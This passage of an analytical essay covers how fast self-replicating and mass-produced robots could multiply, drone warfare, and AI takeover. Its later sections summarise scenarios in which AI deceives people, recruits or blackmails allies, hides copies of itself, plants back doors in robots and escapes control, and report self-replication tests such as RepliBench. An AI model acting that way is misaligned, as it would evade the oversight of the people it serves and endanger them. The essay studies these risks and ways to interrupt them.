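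But the reply only settles what to call the system, without showing that the factories would keep working if the people left. American industry could meet Freitas and Merkle's definition of self-replicating and still shut down within days of a general strike. Machines would need autonomy to multiply against people's wishes, and the example provides no evidence of it.

The argument still shows that no part of a factory is impossible to manufacture, because machines and human workers together can make every kind of machine in the economy. Freitas and Merkle use it as proof that a system can have full closure of materials and energy. They rely on the example of computer viruses for information closure.

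The hard part is combining the ability to make machines with the ability to control the copying. American industry makes its own machines, but people supply much of the control. Computer viruses control their own copying on computers that people supply. These examples don't prove that anyone can build a machine that does both, but bacteria do both, so no law of nature rules it out.

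## How fast the numbers can grow

If somebody built a maker that could copy itself, the danger would depend on how fast its numbers grew, which depends on what the makers build. A factory that builds only product robots adds the same number every year, but if it also builds more factories, the number added each year increases.

Suppose there are x makers, each of them builds b robots a year, and a share s of those robots are makers too. Then

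new makers per year = s × b × x

new product robots per year = (1 − s) × b × x

The first equation works like compound interest, because the more makers there are, the more they add. After t years, x makers become x × e^(sbt), where e is about 2.718. The number of makers doubles every 0.693 / (s × b) years.

The table shows what 100 makers could do in ten years if each builds one robot a year.

| Plan | Makers after ten years | Product robots after ten years |
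|---|---|---|
| Build only product robots (s = 0) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Build half makers, half product robots (s = 0.5) | About 14,800 | About 14,700 |
| Build only makers for nine years, then only product robots | About 810,000 | About 810,000 |

In the second plan, the number of product robots grows exponentially because the number of makers does. An intelligent producer that expanded its own factories could therefore fill the world with simple robots very quickly, even though no simple robot ever built another robot.

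These figures assume that a half-built maker already does half a maker's work. If a copy can do nothing until it is complete, the makers only double each year, and nine years of copying give 51,200 instead of 810,000. Freitas and Merkle work out the cases in between. If each half of a copy starts work as soon as it is ready, one maker becomes 2.25 in a cycle. With thirds it becomes 2.37 and with quarters 2.44, and as the pieces get smaller the number approaches e, about 2.72. A factory can get some of this benefit because a lathe can start cutting before the rest of the factory is finished, but a walking robot with only one leg can't work.

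### When to stop copying

A producer that wants product robots has to decide when its makers should stop copying themselves and start building products. Switching later gives it more makers but leaves them less time to build. In the example above, switching after t years gives 100 × e^t × (10 − t) product robots. The best time to switch is after nine years, which gives about 810,000, compared with about 596,000 after eight.

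Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, solves a similar problem, in which the makers have a job of fixed size and should finish it as soon as possible. Suppose the job takes M times as much work as building one maker. If the makers double k times before they switch, the total time, measured in generations, is

k + M / 2^k

The first term is the time spent copying, and the second is the time 2^k makers need to do the job together. The sum is smallest when 2^k is about 0.69 × M, so the makers should switch from copying to the job when their combined size reaches about 69 per cent of the job's size. The job itself then takes about 1.4 generations, however big it is.

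Hall's example is a microscopic robot arm that copies itself in 28 hours and has to build a system 200,000 times its own size. One arm working alone would need over 600 years. If the arms first copy themselves for 17 generations, which takes 472 hours, there are 131,072 of them, and they finish the job in another 42 hours, for a total of three weeks. Switching from copying to building one generation early or late adds less than 15 hours.

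The arms exist only as a design, but the arithmetic applies to machines of any size. Until the last two days of the three weeks, the arms make only more arms. Anyone watching for the finished product would see no sign of it before then, so it would be better to watch for the arms themselves.

Hall also shows that adding arms doesn't by itself help a maker copy itself faster. A maker with two arms works twice as fast, but if it is also twice as complicated, copying it takes just as long. Specialised machines help if they are simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm and have enough work to stay busy. This favours factories that copy themselves as a whole over single robots that do everything.

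### Wear, imports and crowding

Makers wear out, so their numbers grow only if each maker builds, on average, more than one working maker before it stops. Freitas and Merkle express the same condition as a birth rate that exceeds the death rate.

The table shows how many makers can still build after 30 cycles, starting with one maker that completes a copy in every cycle and assuming that every copy works.

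| Copies each maker builds before it wears out | Makers after 30 cycles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 million |
| 3 | 99 million |
| 7 | 971 million |
| No limit | 1,074 million |

Robots that make two copies before wearing out multiply far faster than those that make only one, but robots that never wear out multiply only about a tenth faster than those that last for seven copies. A replicator can therefore be short-lived and still multiply quickly, if enough of its copies work.

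Imported parts set another limit. Suppose every maker needs one microchip, and 50,000 chips arrive each year. The makers cannot produce the chips themselves because chip factories are hard to copy. If there are 100 makers at first and each builds copies at a rate of one a year, they will be using the full supply of chips after a little over six years. From then on, their number grows by 50,000 a year. After ten years there are about 239,000 makers, compared with 2.2 million if chips were unlimited. Going from 50,000 makers to 100,000 takes one year, reaching 200,000 takes two more, and reaching 400,000 takes another four.

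If each maker also wears out after three years, the number levels off at 150,000, because by then 50,000 wear out every year, as many as are built. The number could go higher if makers recovered chips from worn-out ones.

A similar limit applies to humanoid robots today. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compared the world's output of each component with the number a robot needs. Precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, were the scarcest. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number built in 2025, if nobody else buys any of the reducers.

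People can raise such a limit by building more gear factories. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

Makers can also run out of room. If square factories each build the next one on an adjoining plot, those in the middle soon have neighbours on all sides, and only those at the edge can still build. Freitas and Merkle give a formula for one such layout, 2n² − 6n + 8 factories after n cycles. It matches doubling from the second cycle to the fourth, when there are 16 factories. After 20 cycles it gives 688, while doubling would give more than a million. Robots that can travel to empty ground avoid this for longer, but any population's growth slows as it approaches the limit of the materials and energy it can reach.

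### How fast robots multiply today

Factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. Companies installed more than 600,000 robots during the year. Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* puts the total for 2024 at about 4.66 million, so the total rose by only about 420,000, and roughly three in ten of the new robots must have replaced old ones.

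Annual installations have grown more slowly over the longer term. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 542,000 in 2024, just over twice the number ten years earlier. Sales of professional service robots, nearly half of which move goods, are growing faster. They rose 24 per cent in 2025 to almost 250,000, and at that rate they would double in just over three years.

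Denain and Rivière estimate output and growth by type of robot:

| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

They don't trust the figure for humanoids because doubling output from a few hundred robots is easy, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity rather than work.

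The number of robots grows because people buy them and build factories to make them, so none of these figures is the doubling time of a replicator. Most robots, including robot vacuum cleaners, never help to build another robot.

### What Forethought estimates

Growth could be much faster if AI ran the factories. The fullest estimates are in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, which expects three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might cause a one-time rise in physical output of about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers, and whole networks of factories copy themselves. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom.

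Forethought gives three doubling times for the world's robots. The most recent doubling took six years, though the latest growth rate implies eight. Once AI can direct all physical work, a doubling might take about a year with today's machines. In the long run it might take days or weeks.

Forethought reaches the figure of one year by two methods. One compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes. If a factory worth $1 billion produced $1 billion of new factory equipment a year, it would make its own equivalent in a year. So

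doubling time = value of the capital / value of a year's output

Forethought prints this fraction upside down but uses it correctly in its worked examples. It also gives American manufacturing's 2022 output as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion. Both figures should be in trillions, but the mistake doesn't affect the ratio of 2.1 years. Forethought then assumes that clever management by AI would cut this time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

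The 2.1 years is only a rough guide. Much of what American factories make, such as breakfast cereal, is no use for building another factory, so they would have to switch to making machinery. They also buy ore, fuel and electricity from mines and power stations. A self-replicating system would have to copy those too, and their capital isn't included in the $5.4 trillion. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the time rises to 2.6 years.

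On the other hand, new machines can start work before the whole stock has doubled. If each one started as soon as it was built, the doubling time would be 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. About two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for factories that only build more factories and have people to run them. The speed-up from AI is the least certain number because nobody has been able to measure it.

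Forethought's other method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and does twice as much per hour as an average worker, might do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it earns its price in five months. (Forethought prints this formula upside down as well.)

Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short, because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for a factory that will last for years. If robots doubled quickly, their earnings would have to cover new factories almost at once. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years, doubling in two years makes that part of the robot's cost five times as high. Forethought says that the robot would earn six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8, but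 the conclusion still holds. Even if the whole $100,000 were a charge for buildings and machinery, the robot's earnings would cover the higher cost in about two years. Forethought then halves this estimate, arguing that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

Payback time is a poor measure of how fast robots can replicate. A vending machine may earn back its price in a year, but that money can't produce a second one unless a factory has the parts and time to build it. If millions of robots were put to work, pay for manual labour would also fall, and each robot would take longer to earn back its price. Forethought itself gives the payback method less weight.

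The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix gives "a few years". Solar power provides an independent check. A solar panel typically takes from several months to a year or two to collect as much energy as it took to make. Robots that run on such panels can't double their numbers much faster than that, so with today's technology a doubling time of one to three years seems plausible, but a few weeks does not.

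### Why growth might speed up

Products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. Forethought collected figures from several industries and concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before robots became twice as easy to make. The number of robots would then grow twice as fast.

If the first three doublings take a year each and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the next three take a year and a half in total, and the three after that take nine months. The total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. Nothing can double infinitely often in six years, so some physical limit must end this acceleration.

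Forethought uses animals to estimate the limit on how fast robots could multiply. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Forethought suggests that robots could double theirs in days or weeks. But fruit flies feed on rotting fruit and yeast, which already contain most of the complicated molecules they need, just as the laboratory robots that copied themselves started with finished modules. Duckweed is a better example, because it grows from water, air, minerals and light and can still double in a few days. However, duckweed only has to copy itself, while Forethought's machines would have to be able to rebuild a whole economy.

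Forethought also calculates that there could be 100 trillion robots before they ran out of energy, if they used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed as much power as a human body. Forethought argues that the doubling time would have fallen to days or less by then. At 60 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 6 trillion tonnes, about 3,000 years of steel production at the world's present rate. Nobody has tracked a trend in manufacturing costs over anything like that much growth in production, so this calculation adds little to the comparison with animals.

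### Car factories

A quicker way to get many robots is to convert existing factories. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, by Todd, notes that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tonnes in total. If half of that capacity, by weight, could be converted to making humanoids of about 80 kilograms each, the factories could produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years. If car factories were unsuitable, output would have to grow from about 10,000 a year, and doubling every year would bring it to a billion in 17 years. He guesses that help from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could make growth two to ten times faster than anything in history.

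Comparing them by weight is crude, because a humanoid has many more small motors and joints than a car. One reader replied that factories are rarely the bottleneck. A storm or a shortage of memory chips can stop a car plant, and each plant depends on a region of suppliers around it. That reader expected the change to take 20 years.

Participants in a forum discussion of the article *How quickly could robots scale up* said that making a billion robots a year might need ten times as much lithium for batteries as the world now produces, and that the robots would need a great deal of repair. One participant calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover a million miles and probably wear out two engines and three transmissions. Another was more optimistic than Todd and guessed that superintelligent AI could reach a billion robots a year within about a year.

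Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to a billion in even five years looks unlikely while people are in charge, because output would have to grow ninefold every year, faster than in past industrial booms. Denain and Rivière studied how fast production grew when wars suddenly raised demand. The fastest growth in their main examples was in American synthetic rubber during the Second World War, where output grew 4.65-fold a year. American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year. They estimate that if demand for humanoids took off at the end of 2027, factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, or perhaps 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

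Driverless taxis show that demand and working technology aren't enough for a machine's numbers to grow quickly. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says that Waymo's cars already drive themselves, but the company will still need years to build enough to replace most taxis.

### A machine that copies itself in five weeks

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) gives the shortest estimate for a machine made of ordinary metal. Feynman's "Autofac" is a metal shed one metre across that weighs about 50 kilograms. Inside, a robot 30 centimetres tall operates a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and other tools, all a fifth of normal size.

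Feynman started from the time a skilled machinist would need to make every machine in a full-size workshop, which he put at a year. He then made three adjustments:

- Small tools are faster. A cutter that moves at the same speed has only a fifth as far to go, so the work takes a fifth of the time.
- The robot never sleeps or goes home, which cuts the time to a quarter.
- The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles it.

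Together these give a doubling time of 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year. Feynman expects each Autofac to build at least seven copies before it wears out, so wear would hardly slow the growth. At ten doublings a year, one Autofac would become a thousand in a year and a billion in three. He suggests putting them on the barren parts of Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic.

The arithmetic is right, but every copy needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing the electronics and everything else that isn't steel. In the last five weeks of the plan, the island would need 500 million of these packs. No electronics company could double its deliveries every five weeks for long, so the number of Autofacs would soon grow only as fast as suppliers could deliver the packs. Each Autofac also uses 3 kilowatts around the clock, so a billion would use 3 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as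 the world uses now.

The Autofac also depends on AI. A model in a distant data centre would do the machinist's thinking and refer problems it couldn't solve to a person. The population would double every five weeks, so the total number of requests for help would stay steady only if each machine needed help half as often after each doubling, which Feynman calls "a hope and only a hope".

Someone who had worked for a company that spent more than ten years trying to automate its machining said its robots often ran for six hours or more without help. But workers still had to replace the cutting tips once or twice a shift and then spend up to an hour getting the parts back to the right size. Sometimes they had to clear away tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman replied that a robot with two arms could do all of this. That may be true, but the robot would need AI or a very long list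 of rules.

### What remains without AI

All the short doubling times rely on AI, though it has a different job in each estimate.

| Estimate | What AI does | What remains without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought: about one year | Runs the factories and controls the robots | About two years, if people run the factories |
| Forethought: days or weeks | Improves the machines and directs them | Duckweed and insects, which show that such speeds are possible for living things |
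| Todd: a billion robots a year in under five years | Makes the robots useful enough to buy | Car factories that could build robots, but far fewer buyers |
| Feynman: five weeks | Does the work of a machinist | A workshop that needs a machinist |

Without AI, people have to do the thinking in every case except the plants and insects, so the machines are automated but not autonomous. None of the estimates is for machines that have neither AI nor people. Such machines also could not count on growing faster with practice, because costs fall when someone notices a better way to do things, and a fixed program would build every copy the same way.

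The growth of the robot population would depend on how many copies worked. If a maker attempts one copy a year and lasts five years on average, the birth rate is the share of copies that work, and the death rate is 0.2 a year.

| Share of copies that work | What happens to the population | Time from 100 makers to a million |
|---|---|---|
| All | Doubles every 10 months | 12 years |
| Half | Doubles every 2.3 years | 31 years |
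| A quarter | Doubles every 14 years | 184 years |
| A fifth | Stays the same | Never |
| A tenth | Halves every 7 years | Never |

A maker that worked twice as fast would need only half the success rate, provided it still lasted five years. Nobody knows the success rate of a maker that has to correct its own faults with a fixed program, because nobody has built one that makes its own parts. The number of such makers could double in under a year, take much longer to double, or never double at all.

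## Unintelligent robots made in bulk by an intelligent producer

Robots that cannot copy themselves can still do great harm if somebody builds enough of them. In June 1944, Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. Newspapers called them "robot bombs", which was accurate because they guided themselves. Gyroscopes and a compass kept each bomb on course, while a small propeller on its nose measured the distance flown and sent it into a dive when it had gone far enough. The V-1 had no computer, let alone AI. Germany fired about 10,000 at Britain, killing more than 6,000 people.

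People supplied all the intelligence behind the V-1 flying bomb. Officers chose the target, engineers designed the bomb, and workers, many of them concentration camp prisoners, built it. The bombardment largely stopped when Allied troops overran the launch ramps in northern France. An AI system could in principle do some of these jobs, including choosing the target and running the factory, and the bomb could stay just as simple.

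### Where the intelligence sits

A simple product robot is enough for an attack because it has only one job. The producer does the difficult work of planning, getting parts, repairing machines and dealing with the unexpected. Faults also matter much less than they would in a replicator. If one robot in ten fails, the producer can make up the loss by building 11 per cent more.

The robot still needs some way to find its target, and it matters where the decisions come from.

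| Type of robot | What chooses the target | What happens if the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Whoever set the program before launch | Nothing, as it needs no link |
| Remote control by a person | The operator | It loses its guidance |
| Remote control by AI | Software somewhere else | It loses its guidance |
| AI on board | Software in the robot | It carries on |

A remote-controlled robot may be identical whether a person or an AI system sends its commands, so an engineer who took apart a captured drone might find no AI in it even if AI had directed the whole attack. Jamming the drone's radio would cut it off from that AI, but would not affect a robot that follows a fixed program.

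A robot with a fixed program can only hit a target whose position the producer knows in advance. This is enough to attack a power station or a city, but a robot needs an operator or AI to follow a moving person or vehicle.

### Drones

Drones are the best present-day example of simple robots made in bulk, with about 16 million made each year. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, up from more than 1.5 million in 2024. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a programme that would grow from a first order of 30,000 attack drones in 2026, at about $5,000 each, to a final order of 150,000 at about $2,300 each. The Ukrainian and American figures are purchasing plans, so they don't show how many drones the factories delivered.

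Pilots fly most of these small drones by watching video from the onboard camera. Larger ones may need no pilot. The basic version of the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, much as the V-1 did.

People do much of the work of making drones. Ukrainian workers solder and screw small drones together by hand, and volunteers have built them at kitchen tables. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that Russia's main Shahed factory had recruited about 200 African women, who worked alongside vocational students as young as 16. Many of the motors, cameras and circuit boards in both countries' drones come from Chinese factories, which also employ people.

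This labour does not seriously limit how many robots a producer can make. If assembling a small drone took two hours, 4.5 million would take 9 million hours, or about 5,000 people working full time for a year. A producer could therefore make millions of simple robots without an unattended factory, using a few thousand workers who may not know or care what the robots are for.

### Weapons without operators

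Flying the drones may take more people than building them. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in wooden cabins on lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked several airbases. President Zelensky said 117 drones took part, each with its own operator, and that the operation had taken about a year and a half to prepare.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years about weapons that need no operators. A million rifles need a million soldiers to fire them, and the soldiers need food, training and officers, and may refuse to shoot. If a weapon can find and attack people by itself, one person can launch a million of them. The size of an attack then depends only on how many weapons the attacker can afford, which would make them weapons of mass destruction.

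In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell said that a flying weapon could be as small as a tin of shoe polish, and that a shipping container could hold a million. These figures are roughly consistent if the weapons need no packaging. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per weapon, which is roughly the size of a small tin.

Russell's weapons would have AI on board because they have to recognise people in places they weren't programmed for. His argument also applies to robots without AI if an AI system flies them remotely, since that would also remove the need for a million pilots. It applies to robots that follow fixed programs only if their targets don't move.

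In 2017, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied in the magazine IEEE Spectrum to Russell's warning. He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, or that terrorists could obtain and launch them in huge numbers. He also argued that people would develop defences, some as simple as netting.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to both men's views. Governments now buy millions of small attack drones, though mainly to use against soldiers and equipment. Both armies have hung nets over long stretches of road and jam each other's radio links. These defences save many lives near the front, but no country could put nets over all its towns.

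"Money alone" is also too simple. The attack on the airbases needed lorries, drivers, a warehouse and explosives as well as pilots. AI could have replaced the 117 pilots, but the attack would still have needed the rest, and each was a chance for the Russian authorities to discover the plan.

### States, companies and criminals

A state has the fewest obstacles. It can order its own factories to build robots, pass laws to get materials and keep the work secret. If AI ran the factories, the state would also depend less on workers and soldiers who might refuse to take part. An older paper published by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology research, argues that military production fully automated by advanced AI would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start building first, because a late start could leave it hopelessly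 behind. Once both were heavily armed, the side that struck first would have an advantage.

The danger from unintelligent robots made in bulk comes from people's decisions and the speed of production. It would exist even if the weapons were as simple as the V-1 and every factory needed workers. A company with the same factories would have similar abilities, but it would need a government's permission to operate and customers to pay for the robots.

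*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI helps criminal groups most with weapons that are hard to make because they require specialized knowledge, and much less with those that require scarce materials or large-scale manufacturing. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed because its members lacked the expertise. It also had trouble with ordinary manufacturing, finishing only one of the roughly one thousand automatic rifles it set out to make.

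Small drones are easier for criminals to get than rifles were for Aum, because anyone can buy the parts or the whole drone. A thousand drones at $500 each would cost half a million dollars, which many criminal groups could afford. Finding a thousand pilots and enough explosives would be harder. AI that could fly the drones would remove the need for pilots, but the group would still have to find the explosives. A criminal group with AI is therefore more likely to carry out a large attack with bought drones than to run a secret factory that makes millions of them.

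### An AI system acting against its operators

The third possible producer is an AI system that takes control of factories to pursue its own aims. Forethought writes that "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure", and concludes that a faster build-up of robot factories would let AI overthrow humanity sooner. It does not describe these routes in detail.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by the researcher Holden Karnofsky, fills in some of the steps. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems are only about as capable as people but very numerous. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If they worked together against people, they could go through these steps:

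1. They recruit human allies with money, threats, deception or promises.
2. The allies rent servers and buy property on the AIs' behalf, so that on paper everything belongs to people.
3. The AIs use these sites to earn more money, build factories and design weapons.
4. They help people manufacture large numbers of robots that contain back doors, hidden ways for the AIs to take control later.

The last step is the most relevant to unintelligent robots. Companies would build the robots openly and customers would pay for them, so the AIs would not need a secret factory. The robots could be as simple as a delivery cart, as long as they took orders over a network.

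The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014), involving an AI far more intelligent than people. In the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*'s summary, researchers build an AI that learns to improve itself and becomes vastly more capable. It plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, then acts openly, perhaps starting by killing everyone who might oppose it. In Bostrom's example of such a strike, the AI has spread tiny factories around the world at undetectable concentrations. At a set time, they produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots that seek out people.

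The mosquito robots are product robots, but the factories may be replicators, since Bostrom notes that a single weapon is enough to start with if it can copy itself. Nobody has built anything like these factories, and whether they are possible is disputed. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that greater intelligence need not bring a corresponding increase in power. He suggests that a superintelligent computer might compare to people more as an elephant does to a mouse than as a man does to a mouse.

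Toby Ord, another philosopher, thinks the emphasis on robots is a mistake. In a chapter of *The Precipice* (2020), reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he writes that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took control of large parts of the world by persuading other people to fight for them. An AI that could persuade or force people to act for it "wouldn't need robots at all". In his example, an AI hides thousands of copies of itself on poorly protected computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money and then pays or blackmails people. Ord says this would make it as powerful as a wealthy criminal organisation and much harder to eliminate. He calls the steps from there to world control more speculative.

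Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* reaches a view between these two. It sets aside exotic technology and superhuman persuasion, and still finds that a fast AI with a good memory and superior planning could be dangerous. Such an AI would start by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet. Eventually it would need a way to give orders to people, and it would "plausibly build robots". Where it started would matter a great deal, because an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however intelligent it was.

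Ord is right that an AI could gain power without robots, since human rulers have always depended on other people for physical work. But followers can desert, disobey or inform the police. Robots would matter most to an AI that wanted to stop depending on people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same distinction in its title, because an AI that killed everyone would need machines to do the work people had done.

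### Software copies quickly, but bodies need factories

An AI that turned against its operators could multiply its software much faster than its robots. Nintil gives the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as about 350 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would copy it in under five minutes. According to Forethought, a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions.

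A copied program still needs a suitable computer. Nintil argues that advanced models are too large for ordinary computers, so an AI could spread usefully only to large data centres, whose owners could secure them. The essay's reviewers objected that engineers can compress models, and that an AI could use part of a data centre without its owners noticing. One cited a simulation in which training a large model over the internet took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as usual. Nintil accepted that its argument might be wrong.

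In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published RepliBench, a set of tests that measures four of the skills involved: getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task. This fell to 9 of the 20 groups when only the hardest versions counted.

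The models could rent computers and copy weakly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. It later found that the best models' success rate on such tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

These results could overstate or understate the risk. The models did the tasks separately in a test environment, so they never had to complete the whole sequence while someone tried to stop them. An escaping AI might also be noticed before it had made ten attempts. But the models tested in RepliBench are now well over a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

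In a more recent experiment, AI agents looked for weaknesses in computers, broke in and then copied themselves, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They completed the whole sequence in about 37 per cent of attempts, although the researchers had given them ready-made tools for the copying.

A self-copying AI is a replicator, but it makes none of the hardware it runs on. It can multiply rapidly until it has used all the suitable computers it can reach, and then only as fast as factories build more. Copying the AI would not provide any more motors either. The copies could help design a factory and direct its workers, but somebody would still have to do the physical construction.

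### Would an AI destroy the industry it depends on?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues in detail that an AI that needs human industry has a reason not to destroy it. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge behind that supply chain is unwritten, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship. The electricity grid also needs people to run and repair it. An AI that suddenly killed everyone would therefore probably destroy itself too.

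AI Impacts considers several objections. An AI might work out how to do all these jobs, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than they would notice it lying. It might persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but it would need a great many people in many countries to cooperate. The argument would fail if the AI did not care about its own survival, but such an AI would probably have no long-term goals, and so less reason to seize control.

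A reader replied that the article overstates the difficulties because it doesn't consider them from the position of an AI trying to solve them. For example, suppose an AI controlled a million chips, each good for six years of use, but could manage with 10,000 at a time. If it kept the rest switched off as spares, and they did not deteriorate in storage, the supply would last 600 years. Even if most of the spares went bad, the AI would have decades to learn to make new ones.

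An AI with no robots to do maintenance would run short of electricity long before it ran short of chips. Fortune (2026) points out that data centres and power grids depend on the constant work of electricians, repair crews and other technicians. The AI might last longer on a few solar farms than on a national grid, but panels, cables and cooling systems also break.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has proposed a test for when this dependence ends. An AI population is "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. It would need robots to run mines, chip factories and power stations. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population would more likely than not exist within ten years.

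The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In a discussion with Cotra in Asterisk, he gives a median estimate of 50 years and a less than 10 per cent chance within 20 years. He expects robots to have trouble with delicate handling and to need frequent repairs. He also suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

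Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage, in which AI makes all the decisions and tells people what to do through earpieces. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough if robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered all over the world. For example, if an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

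An AI's dependence on people is a fairly strong reason to doubt that it would suddenly kill everyone before it could replace them, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would do lesser harm. Cotra notes that AI systems might take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical work. An AI could also use simple robots to destroy a city or threaten a government without damaging the industry it needs. States and criminals build weapons even though they depend on industry too.

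### Where people could stop it

All three producers need supplies, and other people can interrupt them at several points.

- **Parts.** A million small drones with four motors each need 4 million motors. They also need a million sets of electronics and, if each carries a kilogram of explosive, 1,000 tonnes of it. Explosives are the easiest of these to control, because few buyers have an innocent reason to order them by the tonne.
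- **Purchasing.** Banks and suppliers can check who is buying. The AI models in the British tests had trouble with identity checks, but an AI that had recruited human allies could have them do the buying.
- **Power.** Assembling drones takes little electricity, so cutting the power is a poor way to find or stop a small workshop. It works better against an AI, since a large data centre uses as much power as a town and cannot move.
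- **Sites.** Chip plants and motor factories are large and hard to hide. Final assembly can take place in ordinary buildings, and Karnofsky points out that the authorities may not see the danger if the owner on paper is a person.
- **Transport.** If a packed drone takes up 10 litres, a million would fill about 150 shipping containers. Inspectors might find some of them, but Ukraine's lorries reached the Russian airbases unnoticed.

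These measures work best against a criminal group or an AI in hiding, because both must buy from people who could refuse or report them. They are much less effective against a state, which controls its own police and customs officers. Other countries can restrict exports to that state, but investigators have repeatedly found American and European chips in Russian drones despite sanctions.

Closing a factory stops production but does not remove the robots already in storage. In 1944 the capture of the launch ramps made the remaining V-1s in France useless, because they could not take off without a ramp. A small drone, however, can take off from a lorry or a garden, so a stockpile would remain dangerous after the factory closed.

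### What self-replication would add

Self-replication would add little to most of these dangers. Factories already make millions of drones a year, and a producer can get more by ordering them or taking over robots that others have bought.

Hall's formula for when makers should stop copying themselves implies that copying saves time only if the job takes more than twice as much work as building another maker. Suppose a factory completes a drone every ten seconds and would need a year to build a second factory like itself. It could make a million drones in 116 days, so copying itself first would delay the job. Making 10 million drones would take about 3.2 years without copying, or 2.6 if the factory built one copy first. Copying becomes a great advantage only when the producer wants far more robots than today's industry could supply.

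Self-replication would also matter to a producer that could not buy from anyone. A set of factories that made all its own parts, including chips, would be safe from export controls and suspicious suppliers, and would give an AI the independence from people that it now lacks. Such a producer might also begin with something small enough to hide, as in Bostrom's scenario, rather than a factory that inspectors could find. The system would still have to overcome all the difficulties described earlier in making parts and handling faults. But an intelligent producer could use AI to handle the faults, which makes its task easier than that of a replicator with no AI.

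And if its makers could copy themselves without its help, shutting down the producer would no longer end production.

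## Replicators that nobody directs, and designs meant to stop them

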